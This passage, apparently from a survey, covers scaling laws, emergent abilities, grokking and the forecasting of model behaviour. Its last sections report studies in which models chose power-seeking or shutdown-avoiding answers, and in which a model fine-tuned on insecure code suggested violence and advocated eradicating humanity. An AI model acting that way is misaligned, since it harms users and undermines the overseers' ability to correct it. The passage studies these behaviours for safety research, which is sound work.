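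Hoffmann's formula also contained a mistake, although the advice to scale model size and data equally still held. Besiroglu and colleagues read the losses off the colours of a published graph and found that the original constants didn't fit them well. One of the lead researchers at DeepMind then confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. The faulty constants implied about 70 tokens per weight, while Hoffmann's two other methods, and Chinchilla itself, used about 20. The stated uncertainty was also so small that justifying it would have taken some 600,000 training runs.

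The error was easy to miss because it made little difference within the range of the data. For the smaller model in the table, the faulty constants give a loss of 2.978, which is 0.008 below the corrected value. For the larger model they give 1.921, which is 0.053 too low.

The form of the equation is also uncertain. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a version in which the effects of size and data are not simply added together. On one full set of runs, this version's error when extrapolating to larger models was about a third of the standard formula's. For the farthest extrapolation, the two were about equally accurate.

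### The forecast for GPT-4

In March 2023 OpenAI reported the best-known test of a scaling law. Shortly after GPT-4 began training, OpenAI's engineers predicted its final loss without using any results from that run. They took models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute, measured their losses on internal code that was not in the training data, and fitted those losses with a constant plus a power of the compute. GPT-4's final loss was very close to the prediction.

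OpenAI didn't publish the model's size or the amount of computing used to train it, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation. A company also has little reason to publicise a forecast that failed. Still, a prediction made in advance over a factor of 10,000 is much stronger evidence than a curve fitted afterwards. The prediction covered only the average loss, and scores on particular tasks are often harder to predict.

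### Finding the law in very small models

Even 1/10,000 of the computing for a frontier model costs a great deal, so researchers would like to work with much smaller models. But a survey that Lourie and colleagues cite found that scaling laws fitted to models with 100 million weights or fewer were unreliable. Lourie and colleagues argue that small models do follow scaling laws, and that researchers miss this because they tune the hyperparameters too little.

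They fitted the standard formula to models with 4 to 34 million weights, checked it on models with 67 to 134 million, and kept models with 268 million for the final test. At each size they tried many random configurations of hyperparameters and used the best results. With 4 configurations per size, they saw no law. With 16, the results were still too noisy to fit one. With 64, a law appeared but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it was accurate.

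Other choices mattered less. Six ways of counting the weights all gave a reasonable law, which suggests that the counting method alone need not ruin a fit. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training cut the squared error of the test prediction by 98%, but the law was recognisable without it.

Small models need such a long search because good configurations are rarer for them. The share of random configurations that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss was 7.9% at 4 million weights and 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries would all miss this range 72% of the time for the smallest models and 27% of the time for the larger ones. The range is also wide. At about four characters per token, 0.1 bits per character is nearly 0.3 on the loss scale used in the table, so fitting a precise law requires configurations much closer to the best.

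Lourie and colleagues also estimated how many independent directions in the space of hyperparameters affect the loss near its minimum. If there are γ such directions, the expected gap to the best loss after M random tries shrinks as M^(−2/γ). Ten times as many tries reduce the gap a hundredfold when γ is 1, but only about threefold when γ is 4. They found that γ fell to about 1 as the models grew. This may be why several rules for carrying hyperparameters over to large models, including μP, work reasonably well.

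The largest test model was only eight times the size of the largest model used for fitting. Extrapolating farther is risky even with good tuning. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to separate samples of 128 runs, the curves agreed near the data, but the estimates of E varied widely. In a very large model the other two terms almost vanish, so an error in E produces a nearly equal error in the forecast.

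This affected a comparison between two transformer designs. Transformers contain normalization steps, which rescale the signals, and engineers can put them before or after the main calculation in each block. Models with normalization first did better at the sizes tested. The extrapolated curves eventually crossed, with normalization afterwards doing better, if each design had its own E, but not if both shared one. Lourie and colleagues preferred normalization first, which was also easier to tune and is now standard.

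Their method takes far less computing than working at full scale. If the amount of data grows in proportion to the model's size, a single run with a billion weights takes as much computing as 1,024 runs with 34 million, or 65,536 runs with 4 million. But they recommend the method only for comparing model designs on fixed data, because equal loss no longer implies equal abilities if the data change too.

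### Reinforcement learning and curves that level off

After a language model learns to predict text, companies usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes successful answers more likely. The usual measure is the pass rate, the fraction of attempts that succeed. Since it can't exceed 1, its growth must eventually level off.

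Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, therefore replaced the power law with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C₀/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C is the computing used so far, and C₀ is the amount needed for half of the total gain. B sets how steep the curve is. A and B have different meanings here than in the formula for the loss. If the pass rate starts at 0.2, the ceiling is 0.6, B is 1 and C₀ is 1,000 hours, the pass rate reaches 0.4 after 1,000 hours, 0.56 after 9,000 and 0.596 after 99,000.

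In their largest experiment, they trained a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems. The curve, fitted to the first 50,000 hours of processor time, closely predicted the pass rate on new problems of the same kind up to 100,000 hours. Three repeated runs of their method suggested an uncertainty of about 0.02 in the curve's ceiling.

The ceiling depended on the training method. With one early method, using more precise arithmetic in the last step of the model raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Some methods that led at first fell behind later, so an engineer who compared them only on short runs would have chosen a worse one. In the final recipe, undoing any single improvement hardly changed the ceiling, though it often slowed training.

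Doubling the computing of a run already under way is a modest extrapolation compared with the factor of 10,000 for GPT-4. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* that one can't reliably identify the ceiling until a run has begun to level off. For shorter runs, they used a simpler formula in which each tenfold increase in computing adds the same amount to the pass rate.

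They applied it to chess, where it was feasible to vary both stages of training. They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion weights to predict moves in human games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. The loss on human games, measured before the second stage, predicted the pass rate after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Models trained on more games also improved faster. A smaller experiment on mathematics, with only one model size, showed the same pattern.

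*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two formulas by fitting both to the first 200 steps of two training runs, then continuing the runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the computing. Over the first 200 steps the curves were often almost indistinguishable. Later, a model trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics problems but much less so for coding and planning.

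They also derived both formulas from a simplified model that first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. In this model, each formula is a good approximation over a limited stretch of training, so a close fit over such a stretch doesn't show which is right. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that the best model size, batch size and learning rate for reinforcement learning each follow a power law as the amount of computing grows.

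### Power laws without a critical point

Physicists know power laws from phase transitions, such as the growth of the magnetization just below a magnet's critical temperature. But a power law alone doesn't show that large networks are at a critical point. The 1/√N rule for independent coin tosses is also a power law, and it involves no phase transition.

To show that a network is critical, researchers must identify an order parameter and the value of some setting at which it changes. They have done this for random networks in which signals neither fade nor explode, where χ = 1 separates two phases. But scaling laws for the loss hold over wide ranges of size and data, and nobody has identified a critical value needed to obtain them.

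Engineers do have to tune hyperparameters, but the results of Lourie and colleagues don't look like the approach to a critical point. The range of temperatures in which a finite magnet looks critical narrows as the magnet grows, whereas the share of good hyperparameter configurations increased with model size.

Simon and colleagues also list scaling laws separately from critical phenomena, placing them among simple empirical laws such as those of Kepler, Boyle and Ohm. People could use those laws, like the early rules about steam engines, before anyone had derived them, but they couldn't tell from the laws alone why they held or when they would fail. Scaling laws are in a similar position until someone can calculate the exponents.

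### Where the exponents might come from

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, proposed a geometric explanation. Suppose the data vary in d independent ways, and the network divides this d-dimensional space into small cells with a straight-line approximation in each. Halving the width of the cells takes 2^d times as many cells, and so 2^d times as many weights. The error of a straight-line approximation then falls to a quarter, and the squared error to a sixteenth. The loss is therefore proportional to

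N^(−4/d)

With d = 8, a network needs 256 times as many weights to cut the loss by a factor of 16.

The prediction worked well for student networks that learned from random teachers, where Sharma and Kaplan could control d, but poorly for language. They estimated the dimension from distances between the internal states of a GPT-type model and got at least 90, which implies an exponent of about 0.044. The measured exponent of 0.076 corresponds to a dimension of 53. They had allowed for larger exponents when the data have extra structure, so the result doesn't contradict the theory, but the prediction was inaccurate.

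The exponent to be explained also depends on the formula used. Kaplan's law for model size, which has no constant E, gives 0.076, while the refitted Chinchilla formula, which includes E, gives 0.35. An exponent of 0.35 would correspond to only about 11 dimensions.

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, connected the exponent to the spectrum of the data, meaning the strengths of its patterns ranked from strongest to weakest. Suppose pattern number i has strength 1/i^(1+a), and a model that is linear in its N weights captures the N strongest patterns. The loss is then the sum of the remaining strengths, about 1/(a × N^a). With a = 0.5, the loss is about 0.2 for 100 weights and 0.02 for 10,000. They also showed that the spectrum depends on the dimension of the data, so this explanation overlaps with the geometric one.

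Their experiments on images suggest that the exponent depends more on the inputs than on the task. Using different images or adding noise changed the exponent, but merging the categories into broader ones did not. They also identified cases in which the exponent is 1 whatever the data. One is when a network is already very wide and the remaining loss comes from its random deviations from the infinite-width limit. All of these power laws arise without a critical point.

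Some researchers now use the theory in reverse. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) fitted an exponent of 0.54 for the amount of data and used it to infer the data's dimension, which would be about 7 under the simplest version of the theory. This calculation assumes the theory is correct, so it can't test the theory. Sharma and Kaplan avoided this problem by measuring the dimension separately.

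A third explanation is based on how networks store what they have learned. Language models seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features must overlap, which is called superposition. The squared overlap between two random directions in m dimensions is 1/m on average. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) found that when overlap is strong, the loss falls as 1/m for many different distributions of features. The losses of four families of open language models matched this pattern.

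If engineers make models deeper in proportion to their width m, the number of weights N grows roughly as m³. A loss proportional to 1/m is then proportional to N^(−1/3), and 1/3 is close to the refitted exponent of 0.35. But a geometric theory with 12 dimensions would give the same exponent, so matching a single exponent is weak evidence for any of these explanations. A better test is to predict the exponent from something measured independently.

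### Predicting an exponent from the statistics of text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) attempted this in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They used two properties of the text to predict how the loss depends on the number of training tokens, D, when neither model size nor compute is the limiting factor.

The first property is how quickly correlations between tokens weaken with distance. Suppose they fall as 1/n^b for tokens n places apart. A correlation estimated from D tokens has a random error of about 1/√D, so a model can detect only those correlations that are stronger than this. Setting 1/n^b equal to 1/√D gives the longest useful distance:

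n = D^(1/(2b))

The second property is how much easier the next token becomes to predict when one knows more of the preceding text. If the remaining uncertainty approaches its limit as 1/n^γ, then putting in the longest useful distance gives a reducible loss proportional to

D^(−γ/(2b))

For TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, they measured γ = 0.325 and b = 0.88, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185. Ten times as much text then lets the model use about 3.7 times as much context and cuts the reducible loss by about 35%. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. They then trained transformers on different amounts of each text, and the measured exponents agreed with the predictions within the uncertainty over most of the range. They adjusted no constants to fit the learning curves. The theory also predicts how to rescale the loss curves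 for different context lengths so that they fall on one curve, and the rescaled curves largely did.

This is a much stricter test than fitting a power law, although not every input was measured from the text alone. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of trained networks, because there are far too many possible contexts to count how often each token follows each one. Several kinds of network, including some that weren't transformers, gave similar values, which supports the researchers' view that γ is a property of the text.

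The experiments were also small. The useful context reached only a few tens of tokens, while leading models train on trillions of tokens and can use contexts of more than 100,000 tokens. In the Wikipedia text, the correlations followed one power law up to about 32 tokens and another beyond that, so the exponent could change with more data. The theory doesn't cover the effect of model size, and nobody has used it to predict the constants in the Chinchilla formula.

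Cagnetta and colleagues suggest, but have not proved, that many deep networks may share these exponents, much as different magnets and fluids share theirs, while shallow networks would learn more slowly. Their derivation assumes that a network quickly learns to use any context whose correlations it can detect, which they tested for contexts of up to 12 tokens. Sharma and Kaplan similarly assume that a network divides up the data efficiently. To derive either law from local rules, theorists would have to show that gradient descent makes a transformer behave as assumed. Bahri and colleagues calculated the loss from the training procedure, but only for linear models, which learn no features. Simon and colleagues still count predicting scaling laws among the field's open problems.

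## Abrupt changes in ability, and whether they are phase transitions, from 2022

Scaling laws predict a model's average loss, but not which tasks the model will be able to do. On some tasks, scores stay near chance as models grow and then rise steeply, although the loss falls smoothly over the same range. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of examples. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and traced the idea to Anderson's *More Is Different*.

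On a test of two- and three-digit arithmetic, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they had 13 billion weights, and Google's LaMDA models did so until they had 68 billion. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion weights or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Even the largest version of GPT-3 failed a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected its design or training method was the cause. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design and 540 billion weights, later scored above chance on that test.

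Wei and colleagues described these changes as phase transitions, meaning dramatic changes that nobody could have foreseen by studying smaller systems. But the thresholds aren't fixed the way a boiling point is. Gopher needed 280 billion weights to do better than chance on about half of the MMLU subjects, while Chinchilla did so with 70 billion.

### How scoring can create a jump

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has k tokens, the model gets each one right with probability p, and the errors are independent. If the test gives credit only for a perfect answer, the expected score is

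p^k

For an answer of 50 tokens, this gives:

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Perfect answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 10 | 0.001% |
| 0.90 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 2.5 | 7.7% |
| 0.98 | 1 | 36.4% |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 60.5% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but the share of perfect answers hardly moves until the accuracy per token passes 0.90.

A small test makes the jump look even sharper. A model that answers 0.5% of questions perfectly would get none right on about 60% of 100-question tests, so it would often seem to lack the ability. On a test with 10,000 questions, it would get about 50 right. Multiple-choice tests can also hide progress. If a model raises the probability of the correct option from 0.05 to 0.24 on a four-choice question, its score doesn't change, because another option must still be more likely.

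Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation by having four models of the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. The jumps disappeared when the researchers counted wrong tokens instead of fully correct answers. When they counted fully correct answers but asked more questions, they found that every model did better than chance. On BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, two all-or-nothing measures, fully correct answers and multiple-choice grades, accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities.

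The formula is only an approximation, because errors within an answer aren't independent. If a model with an accuracy of 0.90 per token made all its errors in the same tenth of its answers, the other 90% would be perfect. Forecasting the score therefore requires knowing how the errors cluster, which the average loss doesn't measure.

### What the scoring leaves unexplained

Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers fell as models grew, even among small models whose scores were near chance. But this didn't let them predict the size at which scores would rise.

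Some jumps also remain when the measure changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested models at many points during training on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar set of questions. Besides accuracy, they recorded the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities. All three measures improved abruptly once the training loss fell below a certain value. Schaeffer and colleagues had found that jumps in the LaMDA models disappeared under the Brier score, so whether a jump remains seems to depend on the models and the tasks.

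### Models that differ only by chance

Most studies train one model of each size, which makes it hard to separate the effect of size from luck. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. The smallest models all failed. At many larger sizes, the models split into one group that could add the longer numbers and another that mostly couldn't.

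The share of successful models generally grew gradually with size, but a single series of models could still show a jump. Suppose the chance of success at four sizes is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The average score rises steadily, but the most common result changes from failure to success between the second and third sizes. Someone who trains one model of each size will probably see a sudden jump, and may see it at a different size if they repeat the experiment.

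*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models (2025)* describes two scores that BIG-Bench proposed for such curves, "linearity" for steady improvement and "breakthroughness" for sudden improvement. Zhao and colleagues found that, on a counting task with the same data and hyperparameters, performance improved very suddenly with size for one random seed and almost steadily for another.

The two groups remained when the researchers scored the models on a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer, instead of on whether answers were perfect. All-or-nothing scoring therefore can't fully explain the split. Size still mattered, since models with a single layer never learned to add the longer numbers, however wide they were. The first highly successful models appeared at three layers, but most models succeeded only at larger sizes.

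Training a large language model dozens of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took one with 0.5 billion weights and randomized its last attention layer and its output layer. They then trained it further on news articles mixed with MMLU questions, and repeated this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, most runs scored near zero. With 10%, some runs stayed near zero and others reached at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. With more than 20%, all the runs scored around 25% or higher. The failed runs hadn't learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, so the experiment is better evidence about how models learn a format than about how they learn the subjects.

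The ordinary training loss of the 80 runs showed no such split, so an engineer looking only at the distribution of losses could not have told that the runs fell into two groups.

### Induction heads

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues looked for the cause of such jumps inside language models. They tested Pythia, a set of public models with copies saved throughout training, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds each. In one task, the model is given the numbers from 1 to 9 and then from 1 to 8, and has to continue with 9.

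All the models with 160 million weights or more learned to do this, but some smaller ones never did. The ability appeared at a different time for each seed, and larger models learned it earlier on average. The probability of the correct answer stayed very low and then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next.

The jump coincided with the formation of new attention patterns. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which calculate attention separately and in parallel. One type of head lets each token draw on the token before it. Another type can then find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. If 9 followed the first 8 in a sequence, for example, the head finds that 8 when it reaches the second one and copies the 9. Researchers call this second type an induction head. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues linked induction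 heads to an abrupt improvement in how well language models use information from earlier in the text.

To test whether the attention patterns caused the jump, Baherwani and colleagues copied the patterns of 16 heads from the model saved just after the jump into the model saved just before it. This recovered most of the missing ability. The task requires both types of head, so a model that has formed only one type gains little.

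The researchers reproduced the effect in a simpler task. The model receives 16 random bits and has to output 16 more. Each output depends on whether the number of ones among three particular inputs is odd or even. Two of these inputs alone give no information about the output, and there are 560 possible sets of three. The loss on each output stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly. When the researchers biased the attention towards the correct inputs, the model learned the task smoothly and almost immediately.

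A model's average loss can fall smoothly even if the model learns each pattern suddenly. Suppose it can learn 10,000 patterns at independent random times, and each one lowers the loss by the same small amount. When it has learned about half of them, the total drop in loss is predictable to within about 1%, like the number of heads in 10,000 coin tosses, but you can't tell from it which patterns the model has learned. Real abilities may depend on one another, which would make the total less predictable.

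### What physicists require of a phase transition

Before calling a sudden change a phase transition, physicists look for an order parameter, a control parameter (the setting, such as temperature, that moves the system between phases), and a change that becomes sharper as the system grows.

The magnet's order parameter grows continuously from zero. In a first-order transition, such as boiling, it jumps between two separate values, as it does for the perceptron with binary weights. We can picture the two values as the lowest points of two valleys. If the control parameter makes the new valley deeper than the old one by δ per unit, a system of d units is in the new one with probability

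1 / (1 + e^(−dδ))

With 100 units, the probability rises from 12% to 88% as δ goes from −0.02 to 0.02. With 10,000 units, the same rise happens between −0.0002 and 0.0002.

The jump in perfect answers fails this test. If the loss per token is ℓ = −ln p, the share of perfect k-token answers is e^(−kℓ). Raising this share from 10% to 90% requires the loss to fall by a factor of about 22, whether the answer has 50 tokens or 5,000. A longer answer moves the jump to a lower loss but doesn't make it sharper in relative terms.

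The graphs that Wei and colleagues collected are also hard to test for a phase transition, because their control parameter is the size of the model. To check whether the change gets sharper as models grow, one would have to vary something else, such as the amount of data, and compare the results at several model sizes. The two groups that Zhao and colleagues found resemble two valleys, but the share of successful models rose gradually. In a phase transition, this rise would have to steepen as the system grows.

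### Grokking

Physicists have come closest to meeting these requirements with grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and much later begins to generalize. Power, Burda and colleagues discovered it in *Grokking* (2022), using a small transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 97, which keeps only the remainder after division by 97, so 90 + 10 = 3. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol and had to complete equations that were not in its training set.

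In the most extreme case, Power and colleagues trained the network on half of the equations for division. It got nearly all of these right within 1,000 steps. It made very little progress on the other half until 100,000 steps, and took nearly a million steps to get almost all of them right. They turned off weight decay in this run to show how long the delay could be.

The delay also depends strongly on the amount of data. On another task, when the training set contained 25 to 30% of the equations, removing 1% of them increased the time to generalize by 40 to 50%. At that rate, removing 5% would make the time to generalize five to eight times as long.

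Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, explained the delay in grokking by how the loss depends on the overall size of the weights. The training loss is low whenever the weights are large enough, but the loss on new examples is low only in a middle range of sizes. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit its training examples quickly but take much longer to reach the range where it generalizes. Using this explanation, they produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic.

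*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) also found grokking in linear regression, which has no hidden units. So a long delay before generalization doesn't prove that a model went through a phase transition, or even that it learned features.

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, nevertheless derived a phase transition for two networks that grok. In one of these, a student with one hidden layer learns from a teacher whose output is a cubic function of the input along a single direction. The order parameter is the overlap between the weights of a student unit and the teacher's direction. The control parameter is

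u = n²σₐ² / (σ⁴dN)

where n is the number of examples, d the number of inputs, N the number of hidden units, σ² the strength of the noise in training, and σₐ² a setting for the size of the output weights.

When u is small, the overlaps fluctuate around zero. In one example, new valleys appear at u ≈ 30.2, with overlaps close to 1 and −1. Since u grows with the square of n, a network at u = 20 would need about 23% more examples to reach this point. Just above it, some hidden units move to the new valleys while others stay in the old one, much as water droplets coexist with vapour. With more data, all the units align with the teacher. The differences in depth between the valleys grow in proportion to d, so the transition becomes sharper in larger systems. Experiments agreed well with the predicted distribution of the weights before and after the transition.

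This theory meets all three requirements, but it describes networks trained with noise until they reach equilibrium. It predicts how their final state depends on data, noise and width, but not how many steps they take to reach it. The simplified calculation also leaves out the gap between performance on training examples and on new ones, although Rubin and colleagues found the same changes in the hidden units with finite datasets. A network might remain in its old state for a long time, as water can stay liquid below its freezing point. To explain the delay this way, physicists would have to calculate how long the old state lasts.

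### How language models compare

For induction heads, the strength of the attention pattern could serve as the order parameter and training time as the control parameter. Larger models form these patterns earlier and more reliably, but not necessarily more abruptly. In experiments by Baherwani and colleagues, the closest thing to sharpening appeared in transformers trained to predict cellular automata. As the rows of cells got longer, training changed from smooth to abrupt. With 512 cells, the model learned immediately if the researchers biased its attention towards the right cells, and made no progress otherwise. But they kept the number of tokens per training step fixed, so models with longer rows were also trained on fewer examples per step.

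Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, claim more on weaker evidence. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million weights to predict the next character in a collection of Shakespeare's works, and tracked quantities such as the average word length and the number of correct words. These quantities changed distinctly early in training, but the change wasn't apparent in the loss. They treat the coherence of words as an order parameter and conclude that phase transitions are a general feature of language model training.

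The experiment used only one model size, so it can't show whether the change sharpens as models grow. The scoring could also explain part of the change, because a word counts as correct only if every letter is right. The experiment shows that what a model writes can change in ways the loss doesn't reveal, but it doesn't establish a phase transition in the physicist's sense.

### Forecasting task scores

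Engineers want to predict abilities whether or not the jumps are phase transitions. As with the loss, averages are easier to predict than individual results. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula that relates a model's loss to its average score over many tasks, but leaves predicting individual tasks to future work.

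*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from that study. Only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On the other 28, scores got worse, changed direction or jumped as the loss fell, or were too noisy to show a clear trend.

Part of this irregularity comes from the way researchers run the tests. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared ten tasks that appeared in two different studies. On a test of common sense, scores changed direction in one study but followed a clean curve in the other, which used more answer choices and differed in other details. On a set of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. For one question-answering task, which of two training sets looked better depended on whether the researchers measured the loss on web pages or on computer code. The 39% figure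 therefore applies to one set of experiments and could rise with better methods.

Predictions are more reliable for models trained on the same data. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) analysed over 6,000 saved copies of language models. Models trained on the same data to similar training losses performed similarly on the test tasks, even if they differed in size or one was a transformer and the other had a very different design. Models trained on different data often performed differently at the same loss.

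Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured performance by the loss on the correct answer instead of the share of questions answered correctly. The loss can improve long before that share does. One of their models never did better than guessing on a set of difficult science questions, but its loss still followed the expected curve.

This result is compatible with the 39%, because two models with the same loss can have the same abilities even if nobody could have predicted those abilities from smaller models. In their 2026 study of small models, Lourie and colleagues assume that this match between loss and ability holds, so that a better design at a given scale can be identified from its loss. The experiments on random seeds are harder to reconcile with that assumption, because scores on an ability can split into two groups across seeds when the training loss does not. The match probably holds better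 for gradual measures over many questions than for a single skill that a model either has or lacks.

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small network to forecast a model's task scores, having given up on finding one formula for every task. The network takes the model's scores during the first 20% of a training run, along with the probabilities the model assigns to 256,000 individual tokens, and predicts the scores for the rest of the run. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 points for S-shaped curves based on the average loss, even though the curves used the true future loss. The network also predicted ranges that should contain 80% of the true scores, and they contained 77.6%.

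The errors averaged about 0.5 points on a test of completing everyday descriptions, but 5.3 points on yes-or-no questions, where always guessing the average score would give an error of 7.0. A low average error can also hide a missed jump. If a method were wrong by 1 point on 65 tasks and missed a jump of 60 points on a 66th, its average error would be only 1.9 points. The network also needs the first part of a training run, so it can't predict a planned model's abilities before training begins.

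### Early warning before a jump

Engineers can get some warning of a jump if they know which ability to look for. The simplest way is to give small models partial credit or ask them many more questions. Schaeffer and colleagues did this and found signs of arithmetic ability in models that had seemed to have none.

Engineers can also fine-tune a small model, or train it further on the task of interest. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Charlie Snell and others in which fine-tuning made some abilities appear in smaller models than they otherwise would. An ability that a small model gains easily through fine-tuning may appear in a larger model without fine-tuning.

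Training several small models with different seeds can reveal an ability before most models have it. If 5% of models succeed, training just one will fail to reveal the ability 95% of the time. With 20 models, the chance of at least one success is 64%, and with 60 it is 95%. Training that many is practical for small models but far too expensive for the largest ones.

Attention patterns have so far been more useful for explaining jumps than for predicting them. Baherwani and colleagues identified the important heads by comparing each model before and after its jump, so an engineer couldn't use their method to predict a jump. The training loss can be even less informative, because in grokking it may be close to zero long before the network generalizes.

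All the methods that give a warning require a test for the specific ability. Wei and colleagues pointed out that nobody explicitly trains language models for many of the tasks they learn to do, and that researchers probably don't know the full range of these tasks. An ability that nobody has thought to test for could therefore appear without warning.

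## Predicting and steering what language models do, from 2023

Test scores measure how capable a model is, not how it behaves in ordinary use, such as whether it gives dangerous advice or claims to have finished work it never did. Such behaviour may be too rare to noticeably affect the average loss, like the one very bad answer per million requests in the earlier example. But a popular model answers so many requests that even very rare behaviours will occur.

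If each of n independent queries has probability p of producing some behaviour, the probability that it happens at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If the probability p that a query produces a behaviour is one in a million, a million queries have a 63% chance of producing it at least once. A test of 1,000 queries would reveal it only 0.1% of the time, and a 95% chance of seeing it takes about three million queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. At a billion queries a day, the behaviour would occur about 1,000 times daily, with a standard deviation of about 32. Anyone who knows p can therefore predict the daily total closely, but a small test can't measure p.

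### Forecasting the worst query

In practice, p differs from query to query. Jones and colleagues call the probability that a query produces the behaviour its elicitation probability. They estimate it by sampling many answers to the query, or by reading the probability of a particular answer from the model. A query that has never produced the behaviour can still count as close to producing it, much as partial credit shows progress on a task that a model always fails.

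Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so Jones and colleagues forecast how the highest value grows with the number of queries. Their method relies on extreme value theory. The average of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve whatever most of the details are, and under fairly general conditions the largest of them tends towards one of three standard distributions. The researchers assumed that one of these, the Gumbel distribution, applies to

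ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then adds the same amount to the highest ψ, so the exponent of p shrinks by a constant factor. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, so the forecast is about 1 in 32,000 (10^(−4.5)) for 10,000 queries and about 1 in 2,400 (10^(−3.4)) for 100,000. In practice, the researchers fitted the line to the ten highest values in the test set.

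They tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. But the average error on a logarithmic scale was 1.7, or a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the values of ψ had an average error of 2.4, or a factor of 250. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they make a model look safer than it is. The simpler method underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

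The method also worked on behavior that nobody was trying to provoke. The researchers gave a model up to 100,000 different job descriptions and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer meant seeking power or avoiding being switched off. Predictions of the highest probability of choosing that answer were off by 0.05 on average. The error rose to 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no job description in the test set had made the model prefer the bad answer.

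These forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, and the test queries came from the same source as the later queries. Real users may ask different things, and attackers change their requests when the first ones fail. As with forecasts of abilities, someone must also first think of the behaviour and write a check for it.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on about 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with programming and receives code with security flaws that the answer doesn't mention. The fine-tuned model sometimes gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, a change few people would have thought to check for. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and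 advocated eradicating humanity. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published their work in 2026.

To measure misalignment, Betley's team had another language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment but at least 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley's team had selected afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour, compared with 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

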